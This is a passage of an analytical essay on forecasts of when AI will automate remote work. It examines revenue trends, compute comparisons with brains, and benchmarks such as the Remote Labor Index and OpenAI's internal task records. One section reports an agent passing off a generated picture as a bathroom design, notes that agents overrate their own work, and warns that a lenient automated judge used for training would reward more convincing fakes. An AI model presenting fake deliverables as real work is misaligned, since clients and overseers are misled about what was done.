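He also considered a straight line. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that rate the target is about 250 years away, which he considers far too pessimistic. His own forecast lies between the two. In linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles, and in exponential growth it stays the same. He expects it to fall by around 30%, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes d years, n doublings take:

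T = d × (1.43ⁿ − 1) / 0.43

Erdil says that changing the 30% figure would change the date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown in the exponential trend would still lead to a forecast of several decades. We check this in the next table, assuming the first doubling takes one year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years from $100 billion to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
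| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |

The case for several decades depends on how sharply growth slows, because a mild slowdown adds only a few years. At 30%, the wait is well above Erdil's median of 20 years. The formula gives 20 years if the first doubling takes about seven months.

The slowdown also makes the choice of target matter more. Halving the target to $10 trillion removes one doubling, which shortens the exponential path by a year but the path with a 30% fall by almost 11 years, because the last doubling there is the slowest.

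### The dotcom comparison

Erdil's main evidence for a slowdown is the combined revenue of internet companies, which doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. Today it is less than $10 trillion. After inflation, he counts at most two doublings since 2000, compared with ten in the decade before. A forecast that extended the 1990s trend would have been badly wrong within a few years.

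This example covers one industry, and he chose it because its growth slowed. But the general expectation of a slowdown doesn't depend on the dotcom boom. Technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue rarely grow by more than 100% a year, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI.

Internet revenue kept doubling until it reached $800 billion, and then its growth slowed. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, so it could double twice more before reaching that size. The dotcom comparison therefore predicts fast growth through 2026, and such growth can't refute a forecast of a later slowdown.

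### Revenue up to late 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Its data-centre chips brought in $107.6 billion of that, 110% more than a year earlier. Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its planned share sale, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its growth over the year comes from a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from press reports on an investor presentation, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

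| Company | Revenue in the latest quarter | Compared with a year earlier | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 2 times | $77.5 billion profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | 12 times | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | nearly 3 times | $10.9 billion loss |

Nvidia's revenue is clearly no longer growing linearly. Its quarterly revenue, multiplied by four to give a yearly rate, rose by $235 billion in a year, about three times the $80 billion of the linear trend. That is growth of 103%, which matches the exponential trend and exceeds what Erdil's middle path predicts. If revenue had started on that path in mid-2024, it would have grown by about 62% over the past year with a first doubling time of one year, or by 88% with a first doubling time of seven months.

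Nvidia's revenue would have to double another 5.4 times from its level in the latest quarter to reach $20 trillion. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in early 2032, which agrees with Erdil's extrapolation of seven to eight years. If the growth rate instead fell by 30% with each doubling, starting now, revenue would reach $20 trillion around 2040, five years before Erdil's median.

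The AI developers have grown much faster than Nvidia. According to You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Their growth sped up as they got larger, when it should have slowed if the industry slows as it grows. Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This makes Anthropic look larger by comparison, but it can't explain a fiftyfold increase in the total.

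Revenue growth has shown some signs of slowing since the summer. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by more than 140% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two flat months are too few to count as a trend, but they are consistent with the start of Erdil's slowdown.

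Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. About a year and a half later, Nvidia's results show no slowdown. This makes the middle path less likely, but most of the predicted slowing would occur over the next six years.

### What revenue can show about capability

A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources that go into AI, not what AI produces. Nvidia's revenue is now more than twice that of the whole generative AI market. Investors and technology companies pay the difference because they expect demand to grow. If they stopped, Nvidia's revenue could fall while agents continued to improve. Another participant thought chip sales had grown so fast partly because manufacturers had switched capacity from other customers to AI companies. They can do that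 only once, and he expected the trend to end between 2027 and 2033.

The developers' revenue is a better measure because it is what customers pay to use the models, though some of that use is subsidised. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss in the third, because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

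Revenue can also grow without any improvement in the models. You and Bye distinguish progress (better models) from diffusion (more people starting to use existing models). They think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving tomorrow. Anthropic's filing reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Most of the growth therefore came from companies that had already adopted Claude. They may have spent more because the models could do more, or because more of their staff had started using them, and the figure is consistent with both.

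Total revenue also doesn't show which jobs AI can do. You and Bye attribute much of the 2026 acceleration to coding agents, which crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT, which increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If coding agents are causing a similar burst, revenue growth will slow once most programmers use them, unless agents become good at other office work. Revenue growth over the next few years therefore depends on whether success in software carries over to other work, which is the same question as in premise 4 of the case for short timelines.

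AI developers' revenue would reach any given level some time after AI could do the corresponding work, because companies take time to adopt a tool after it becomes good enough. Nvidia's revenue can rise early, because its customers buy chips before they have the demand. Neither can date full automation to within a few years, but both are hard to fake, and both have now risen faster than a cautious forecaster would have guessed in April 2025.

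### Computing power and human brains

Erdil's other main argument applies Moravec's paradox to speed and cost. AI starts with tasks that brains did not evolve to do, such as arithmetic, and its advantage shrinks as it takes over tasks that brains do efficiently. Erdil estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times as fast as people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times as fast at translation, and less than ten times as fast at agentic work such as compiling a research report from the web.

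If the trend continues, AI will have no advantage left on the last tasks it learns. Erdil concludes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power for remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. He roughly dates this to when the world's AI chips have more total computing power than all human brains.

He measures both in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. In 20 years, if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. He assumes generous spending of $10 trillion a year:

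3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × 10¹³ dollars a year = 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 10²⁶ FLOP per second. Erdil puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so eight billion brains total 8 × 10²⁴. The chips would then have roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equal to four million brains.

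### Testing the sum

The brain estimate is very uncertain. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), published a month earlier, mentions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ operations per second in 1999, ten times Erdil's own figure. But a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about four and a half years, because computing power grows exponentially. Going from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁶ in 20 years takes 14.6 doublings, or one every 16 months. With Kurzweil's figure, the chips would only just match the brains in 20 years.

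The choice of which brains to count matters at least as much. The argument is about people who do remote work, but the calculation counts everyone's brain at all hours, including those of farmers, children and people who are asleep. If one person in ten does remote work for 2,000 hours a year, their working hours make up about 2% of the world's brain time, and matching them would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP per second. On Erdil's own growth path, the chips would reach that level in about seven and a half years, in mid-2032. Although the one-in-ten figure is invented, and part of the world's computing power goes to training models and other uses, counting only the relevant brains removes most of the delay.

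The assumption that an agent needs as much computation as a person is harder to test. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that an agent needs far less. It projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That is as much thinking time as 50 million people. At the computation per person that Erdil assumes, this would require 5 × 10²² FLOP per second, over 12 times the combined capacity of all Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. The two sides therefore disagree about how much work a chip can do as well as when AI will be capable of that work.

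Epoch AI has since estimated that the chip memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use leading models, or billions if they use efficient open ones, according to a summary in *The finances of AI*. Erdil's growth path gives enough computing power for about 18 million brains by the end of 2027. Epoch's range for leading models is two to nine times as high, either because chip production has grown faster than on his path or because an agent needs less computation than a brain. But an agent that runs continuously isn't necessarily doing a person's job. The estimates for leading and efficient models also differ greatly, so the cost of running an agent depends heavily on how good it has to be.

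Erdil's second piece of evidence for parity was revenue per chip. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to an H100, then Nvidia's standard data-centre chip. This was close to world economic output per person, and it hadn't risen since the release of ChatGPT, although models had improved a great deal. He expected no dramatic increase before AI had automated much of the economy, and thought the figure might even fall by 2030.

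Erdil's constant ratio has not held for Anthropic, the AI developer with the largest revenue. Financial Express reports that in the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion, up about 1,200% on the year before, while its spending on computing and infrastructure grew by $14.4 billion, or 329%. Its revenue per dollar of such spending therefore rose from about $0.58 in 2025 to about $1.77 in 2026. However, spending on computing isn't the same as a count of chips, and Anthropic has been unusually successful. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the industry average may have risen much less.

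### Missing algorithms

In his March 2025 essay, Erdil treats the learning algorithm as an obstacle alongside computing power. He lists four things that together should be enough to build a system that can do anything a brain can: the brain's computing power, about 10²⁴ FLOP of training (what a brain performs by age 30), as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found. Developers already have the first three for most tasks, so he thinks the remaining gap is in the algorithm.

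He also estimates how long finding it might take. People have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP on AI so far, and he takes 10⁴⁵ as an upper limit on what evolution could have used. Starting from 10³⁰, if the computation needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten up to that limit, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding it by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for possible faults in the model, but says the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

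The March essay is more optimistic than his April one, and the two use almost opposite methods. In March he warned against forecasting from present capabilities, because most of the value of future AI will come from tasks it can't yet do. In April he extrapolated present revenue. He doesn't say how far above 10% the true chance by 2030 is. The two forecasts are compatible only if that chance is below the 30% he gives for 2035. New abilities also give reason to expect bursts in revenue, such as the one from coding agents, but his middle path includes none.

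Comparing computers with brains has led to at least one successful prediction. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Erdil recounts how the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation the brain uses for vision and predicted that consumer hardware would match it between 2010 and 2020. Computers did become good at recognising objects in that decade. Erdil calls the early work far from rigorous, but says the people doing it were almost alone in seeing that resources mattered more than clever programming.

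### What agentic work costs

Erdil predicted that AI would become slower and more expensive as people used it for agentic, visual and text-heavy work. This still seems right for operating ordinary software through the screen. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 72.7% of the tasks in *OSWorld*, a benchmark of such work, and people at 72.4%, but that agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps and take longer over each step as a task goes on. The post concludes that an agent is no faster than a person at such work, but may produce ten to 100 times as much when writing code and documents, a difference that Moravec's paradox predicts.

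Agents have kept a large advantage over human engineers even on long coding projects. They ported Bun in 11 days instead of about a year, at under $30 for each hour of engineering they replaced. Erdil's limit of ten times human speed has therefore not held for large coding jobs that agents can divide up and test. Their advantage is less clear in accounting, where Claude Fable 5 needed a budget of up to $50 per task to meet just over half the criteria, which is not obviously cheaper than a junior accountant.

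Long documents don't have to slow a model down as much as Erdil feared. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarizes measurements of how long models take to start answering as their input grows. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the delay grew with the square of the input's length, so doubling the text quadrupled the wait. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it grew almost in proportion to length.

Toby Ord argues more broadly that agentic work will stay expensive. He thinks RL helps models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well, so customers have to pay for those outputs to get the benefit. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but the cost of running the model recurs with every task. In a February 2026 analysis, Epoch AI agreed with much of this, accepting that harder tasks often need more steps and that RL does little to fit more of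 those steps into each pass of the model's computation.

The disagreement is over how long the high costs last. Ord looked at what it cost to run models on METR's tasks as their horizons grew, but he compared only models that led the field when they came out. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, because smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones, newer models reason more concisely, and chips improve. In Epoch's example, if building the web interface for a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the same job would cost $500 two years later if costs fell tenfold a year.

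Both can be right, because the hardest tasks that AI can do may always be expensive even if each particular task soon becomes cheap. The cost of each particular task matters more for automating remote work. If an agent could do a job today for ten times an employee's wage, its cost would fall to that wage in 12 to 17 months at Epoch's rates. So even if Erdil is right that agents start out no more efficient than brains, this would delay full automation by a year or two rather than decades. The delay would be longer if costs fell more slowly for agents than for benchmark questions. Epoch warns that this could happen, because a model may need to be a certain size to be a good general agent.

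Erdil's calculation concerns the total demand for chips, which lower prices don't reduce. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that companies' total spending on AI was rising even as the price of generating text fell. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. If everybody tried to use agents this heavily, the supply of chips would limit adoption long before there were enough chips to match the computing power of all human brains.

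### Research as a shortcut

All of this could change quickly if AI automated AI research first. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is no easier to automate than other remote work. He also argues that most important improvements in software only work at large scale, so researchers need more chips to find them. He calls these arguments "not very strong", and gives about a 10% chance that within a decade progress in algorithms speeds up tenfold for several months while computing power at most doubles. AI 2027 replies, in effect, that research needs only part of what remote work needs. It argues that coding and running experiments are easier for AI than dealing with clients, and that a million fast copies could run on 6% of a company's chips, leaving most of the rest for experiments. Events since then have gone somewhat against Erdil, who expected no substantial acceleration before AI had automated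 much of the economy. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and attributed most of this to AI. But a doubling is far from a tenfold increase, and if Tadepalli is right that growing computing power for experiments explains much of it, then computing power does limit research, as Erdil argued.

### Views in 2026

None of Mechanize's three founders, Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett, seems to have published a new date in 2026. FutureSearch's April 2026 comparison of researchers' published forecasts, *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, includes Erdil and Besiroglu. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu did not. Everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. They may have been responding to the strong models of those months, or to one another and the news.

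The surprise of Epoch AI's staff is better documented. Before the 2026 acceleration, Epoch AI compared the two developers' growth and warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get larger, and that Anthropic might already have slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year. Both companies also reportedly expected slower growth in 2026. In August, You and Bye called the acceleration "simply astonishing". Epoch AI publishes such newsletters as their authors' views, so this isn't an official change of position.

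You and Bye don't give a date for the automation of remote work. They calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, but they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth slows before then, or AI will have changed the entire economy. They say 2026 could be the last big burst of revenue growth for language models, after which revenue would grow like that of earlier technologies. Alternatively, each new level of ability could start its own wave of adoption, and revenue growth would slow only when the models stop improving. If the developers' combined revenue triples again by August 2027, it will pass $300 billion a year.

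## How many freelance projects agents can complete

The Remote Labor Index gives more direct evidence than revenue of which jobs AI can do. For the index, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI give agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 15.8% by mid-2026. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, which complicates forecasts that extrapolate task horizons.

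### How the index works

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from other sources and kept 240 after review. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Together, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are very large.

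The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development, but not bookkeeping. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work that nobody can judge straight away, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out most writing, because AI could already do much of it.

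Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, judging as a reasonable client would, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The team had tried scoring projects against lists of criteria, but found that work could meet the criteria and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two people who each approved a random 3% of projects would agree about as often. Two other checks are more reassuring. The team re-examined every approval, and two of its members re-judged agents' work on 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections. Outsiders can inspect only ten projects, because the team keeps the others private to keep them out of models' training data. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks, rates the index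 "Not enough info".

### Redesigning an apartment

One client wanted a new bathroom and new furniture layouts for an apartment. The agent gets a scanned floor plan, photographs and some measurements. It must produce three bathroom designs, each with realistic pictures and the 3D model used to make them, draw six furniture layouts, and trace the old plan as a clean technical drawing. For the best layout, it must also add plans for the lighting, electrical outlets and floors.

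The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three agents delivered for a bathroom design project. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the picture didn't show an actual design. The agent's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but its work wasn't good enough for a client to accept as finished.

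The reason is easier to see on a smaller project, in which the agent had to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but up close, the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded.

Failures in 2025 were often more basic. Mazeika and colleagues found that 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupt or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. They also found that 45.6% were of poor quality and 14.8% had files that contradicted one another, for example when a house looked different from one view to the next.

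### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The rates below come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard. The last column converts them into projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |

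An earlier completion rate of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model before the team could evaluate it on the rest. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

Scale Labs gives no margins of error, but a standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 1 to 5% for Manus and 12 to 21% for Fable 5, so the rise is much too large to be due to chance. The differences between the first three agents in the table could easily be due to chance.

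Fable 5 is the newest model on the leaderboard. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6 Astra, which METR's latest horizon chart includes, or for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the index doesn't yet show whether the rise continued into the autumn.

This trend can be extended only tentatively, because it rests on two points and the agents didn't work under the same conditions at both. The automation rate rose about sixfold in eight months, but it can't exceed 100%, so the odds of success are a better guide. They rose sevenfold, from 1:39 to about 1:5. If they rose sevenfold again every eight months, the automation rate would reach 58% after eight more months and 91% after 16, which would be consistent with the shortest forecast timelines.

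### Better models or a better setup

In 2025, an agent using Scale AI's software usually had an hour to complete a project. The spending limit was $30, though the average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours and $50 per project, plus a powerful graphics chip if the task needed one. Fable 5 got $150 because its tokens cost more. The agents also had over 30 professional programs for design, video and sound.

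Each model ran in its developer's own coding tool, and the team had added the ability to take screenshots and click. Some agents could also do this in 2025, but it didn't always help. GPT-5 completed about four projects using text commands and about two operating the screen.

One addition was a second agent that acts as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files and compares them with the brief, and the first agent revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results but doesn't say by how much. It also doesn't report testing an older model in the new setup, which would have separated the effect of the setup from that of the newer models.

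Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are the best available comparison because they worked in the same tool with the same kind of critic. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but this was meant to cover its higher prices, so the better model probably accounts for the near doubling. The remaining increase, a factor of about 3.3 from Manus to Opus 4.8, could come from better models, the better setup or both.

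Whether the setup or the model helped doesn't matter to an employer, who can buy both, but it matters to a forecaster because going from one hour to 24 is partly a one-off gain. The extra resources also add to the cost. If every attempt by Fable 5 used its full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing, more than the $633 that professionals charged on average. Actual spending should be lower, since the team chose limits that most attempts wouldn't reach, but the client would also have to work out which sixth of the projects to accept.

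### Success did not fall with length

A task horizon makes sense only if agents succeed less often on longer tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken the professionals, each model's success rate was flat or slightly higher on longer projects.

An agent that completes 16% of projects at every length has no 50% horizon, because there is no length at which it completes half. If its success rises with length, METR's formula may still give a number, but that number would be the length *above* which the agent usually succeeds.

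The Center for AI Safety says that whether agents can complete a project depends more on the kind of work than on its length. A skilled musician can transcribe a recording fairly quickly, and a tester can soon tell whether a real-time game plays well, but agents can't do either. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours.

At about the same time, in early 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks, longer than the median freelance project. If that horizon had applied to the index, a comparable agent would have completed more than half of the projects, but the best agent completed fewer than one in six. This is strong evidence against premise 4, at least in its simple form, that a model's horizon on software predicts how much other remote work it can do.

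Automation may still not be far off. Expecting agents to complete month-long projects only once their time horizon reaches a month assumes that length is what stops them. If they fail because they can't judge how a ring looks or operate a modelling program, then with better vision and more practice with such programs, they could start completing long projects as soon as short ones. Some long projects might not need the time horizon to double again.

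Those who expect slower progress can reply that obstacles remain, and that nobody knows how many. Many involve seeing, hearing and reacting in real time, skills that Moravec's paradox predicts AI will acquire late. The paradox explains the low scores better than it explains their rise, which is fast for a problem that should take decades. But the first projects agents completed were presumably the easiest.

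### How far to trust the flat line

Fable 5 completed about 38 projects, and the team knows how long a human took for only 84% of all projects. Dividing those into four groups by length would put about 50 projects and eight successes in each. The 95% interval for each group's success rate would run from about 8% to 29%, so a real decline from 20% to 12% as projects get longer could easily go unnoticed. The agents of 2025 completed so few projects that their results provide almost no evidence about how length affects success.

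The mix of work can also hide a decline in success on longer projects. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 short projects, 20 coding and 80 audio, and completes 60% of the coding and 5% of the audio, for 16 successes. It then attempts 100 long projects, 50 of each kind, and completes 30% of the coding and 2% of the audio, again for 16 successes. The overall rate stays flat even though longer projects are much harder within each kind of work. To check for this, the team would have to compare success on shorter and longer projects within one category, and it has too few successes to do that well.

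Some freelance projects take a long time because they have many similar parts, such as six furniture layouts, and an agent can draw the sixth without remembering the first five. Such a project may require much less coherence from an agent than one of METR's long tasks, each of which is a single piece of work. The index is therefore only weak evidence that agents can keep to a plan for 100 hours. It is good evidence that hours of human work don't predict success across different jobs.

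The choice of projects also affects the 15.8%. Leaving out writing and including a large share of design and media make agents look worse than they would on freelance work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that actual jobs on Upwork lean more towards software. Leaving out client contact and teamwork probably makes agents look better, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

### An automated judge that was too generous

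Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge the work instead. This judge opened the human's and the AI's versions of a project in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team set the judge's threshold so that it approved about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, roughly the same share that human evaluators had approved. The team then tested the judge on work by two newer models.

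| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for tracking relative progress. But anyone relying on it in early 2026 would have thought that agents could do almost a fifth of the projects.

The judge failed for much the same reason as the agents it was judging, which is that agents are still poor at using 3D modeling software. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake. The critic in the new setup presumably has the same weakness. A developer who used a judge like this one for RL would be training agents to make more convincing fakes.

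### GDPval and OSWorld 2.0

Two other benchmarks of professional work give much higher scores. In GDPval, from OpenAI, the AI gets full instructions for a single deliverable from one of many professions, and people compare its version with a professional's. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents carry out 108 complete office workflows across several programs on a simulated desktop, mostly by clicking and typing. These workflows replace the shorter tasks in *OSWorld*, on which agents had already caught up with people.

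| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human time | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 | Less than half the index's | Median 1.6 hours |
| Typical work | 3D models, video, design, audio | Writing, research, administration | Workflows across desktop programs |
| What counts | A client would accept the work | People prefer it to a professional's | The final state of the computer passes automatic checks |
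| Score | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 47% (Claude Opus 4.1, in 2025) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The GDPval score comes from Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* and is about a year old. OpenAI has since released GDPval v2, which has longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, and readers can't tell from the gain how often the models match a professional.

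The OSWorld 2.0 score comes from MindStudio, which sells software for building agents. It reports that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7% and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. MindStudio doesn't specify whether the score counts only fully completed tasks or gives credit for finishing part of a task. OSWorld 2.0 has both kinds of score, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose each task had ten checks and an agent passed each of them 72.6% of the time, independently. It would score 72.6% with partial credit but finish only 4% of the tasks. Real checks aren't independent, so the gap would be smaller, but it can still be very wide. In APEX-Accounting, the best model met over half of the criteria but rarely got a whole task right.

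OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit and the Remote Labor Index does not, which can account for some of the difference between their scores. A project passes on the index only if a client accepts all of it, so a bathroom design with nine good files and a broken 3D model fails.

GDPval's results are harder to reconcile with the index's, because GDPval also compares an agent's work with a professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47% on GDPval in the same autumn that the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1% of the index's projects. Length can't be the main reason, since agents did just as badly on the index's short projects. Windfall Trust thinks the main reason is the instructions, because GDPval's are detailed while freelancers' briefs leave much unsaid. This is probably part of the reason, but Mazeika and colleagues checked that every brief contained enough information to do the job,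 and the apartment's brief is very detailed. The kind of work seems a better explanation. GDPval's tasks mostly need reading and writing, which models do well, while the index is full of work that an agent has to look at or listen to.

OSWorld 2.0 also requires agents to look at a screen, and their high score on it suggests that using software is becoming less of an obstacle. Agents still lose track of constraints, forget information they found earlier and fail to check results. Being able to operate a modelling program also doesn't mean an agent can judge whether a ring looks good.

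### Clients, colleagues and context

None of the three benchmarks includes a client who changes their mind. In 2025, the instructions for the Remote Labor Index told agents not to ask questions. Some tasks in OSWorld 2.0 require the agent to get information or permission from a user. Another language model can play this user, as in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). But supplying an answer is much simpler than rejecting the first design and asking for something else.

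This omission also makes the comparison with people somewhat unfair to agents. The freelancer's version in the index may be the last of several drafts shown to the client, while the agent gets feedback from its critic but never from the client.

The index also lacks colleagues and context that builds up over months. These matter least in freelance projects, because a client who hires a stranger has to put what the stranger needs to know into the brief, while an employee's job has no such brief. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately excluded open-ended, long-term roles like the bookkeeper's, and they concede that an agent that completed every project in the index might still do worse than people at the work they left out.

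## How agents perform on real tasks inside companies

The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that people do for an employer they know well. AI companies have started to publish records of such work from their own research staff. OpenAI released the first in September 2026, Google DeepMind added figures for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI published a longer series in November. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from these records that agents are far less capable than benchmarks suggest.

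### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI examined sessions in which its researchers had used coding agents for their own work. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on its chart that came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

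The human times are therefore estimates, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they are for someone who already knows its code. OpenAI also leaves out uncertain outcomes. Lee points out that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. OpenAI's figures probably exclude such tasks, which would skew the sample towards work that is easy to check.

The sample also includes only tasks that staff chose to give to agents. Researchers may never hand over tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the 46% is not the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents can do.

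In the September data, a task could count as a success even if a person had intervened, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam reports that OpenAI also updated its method, so the two sets of figures should not be treated as one trend.

### The rise from March to October

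In March 2026, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. By October, they completed more than 23% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they completed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is fast for real work.

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. In the table below, the rates for training runs and inference code come directly from OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the August to October rates for the broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure. The other two rates come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

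| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

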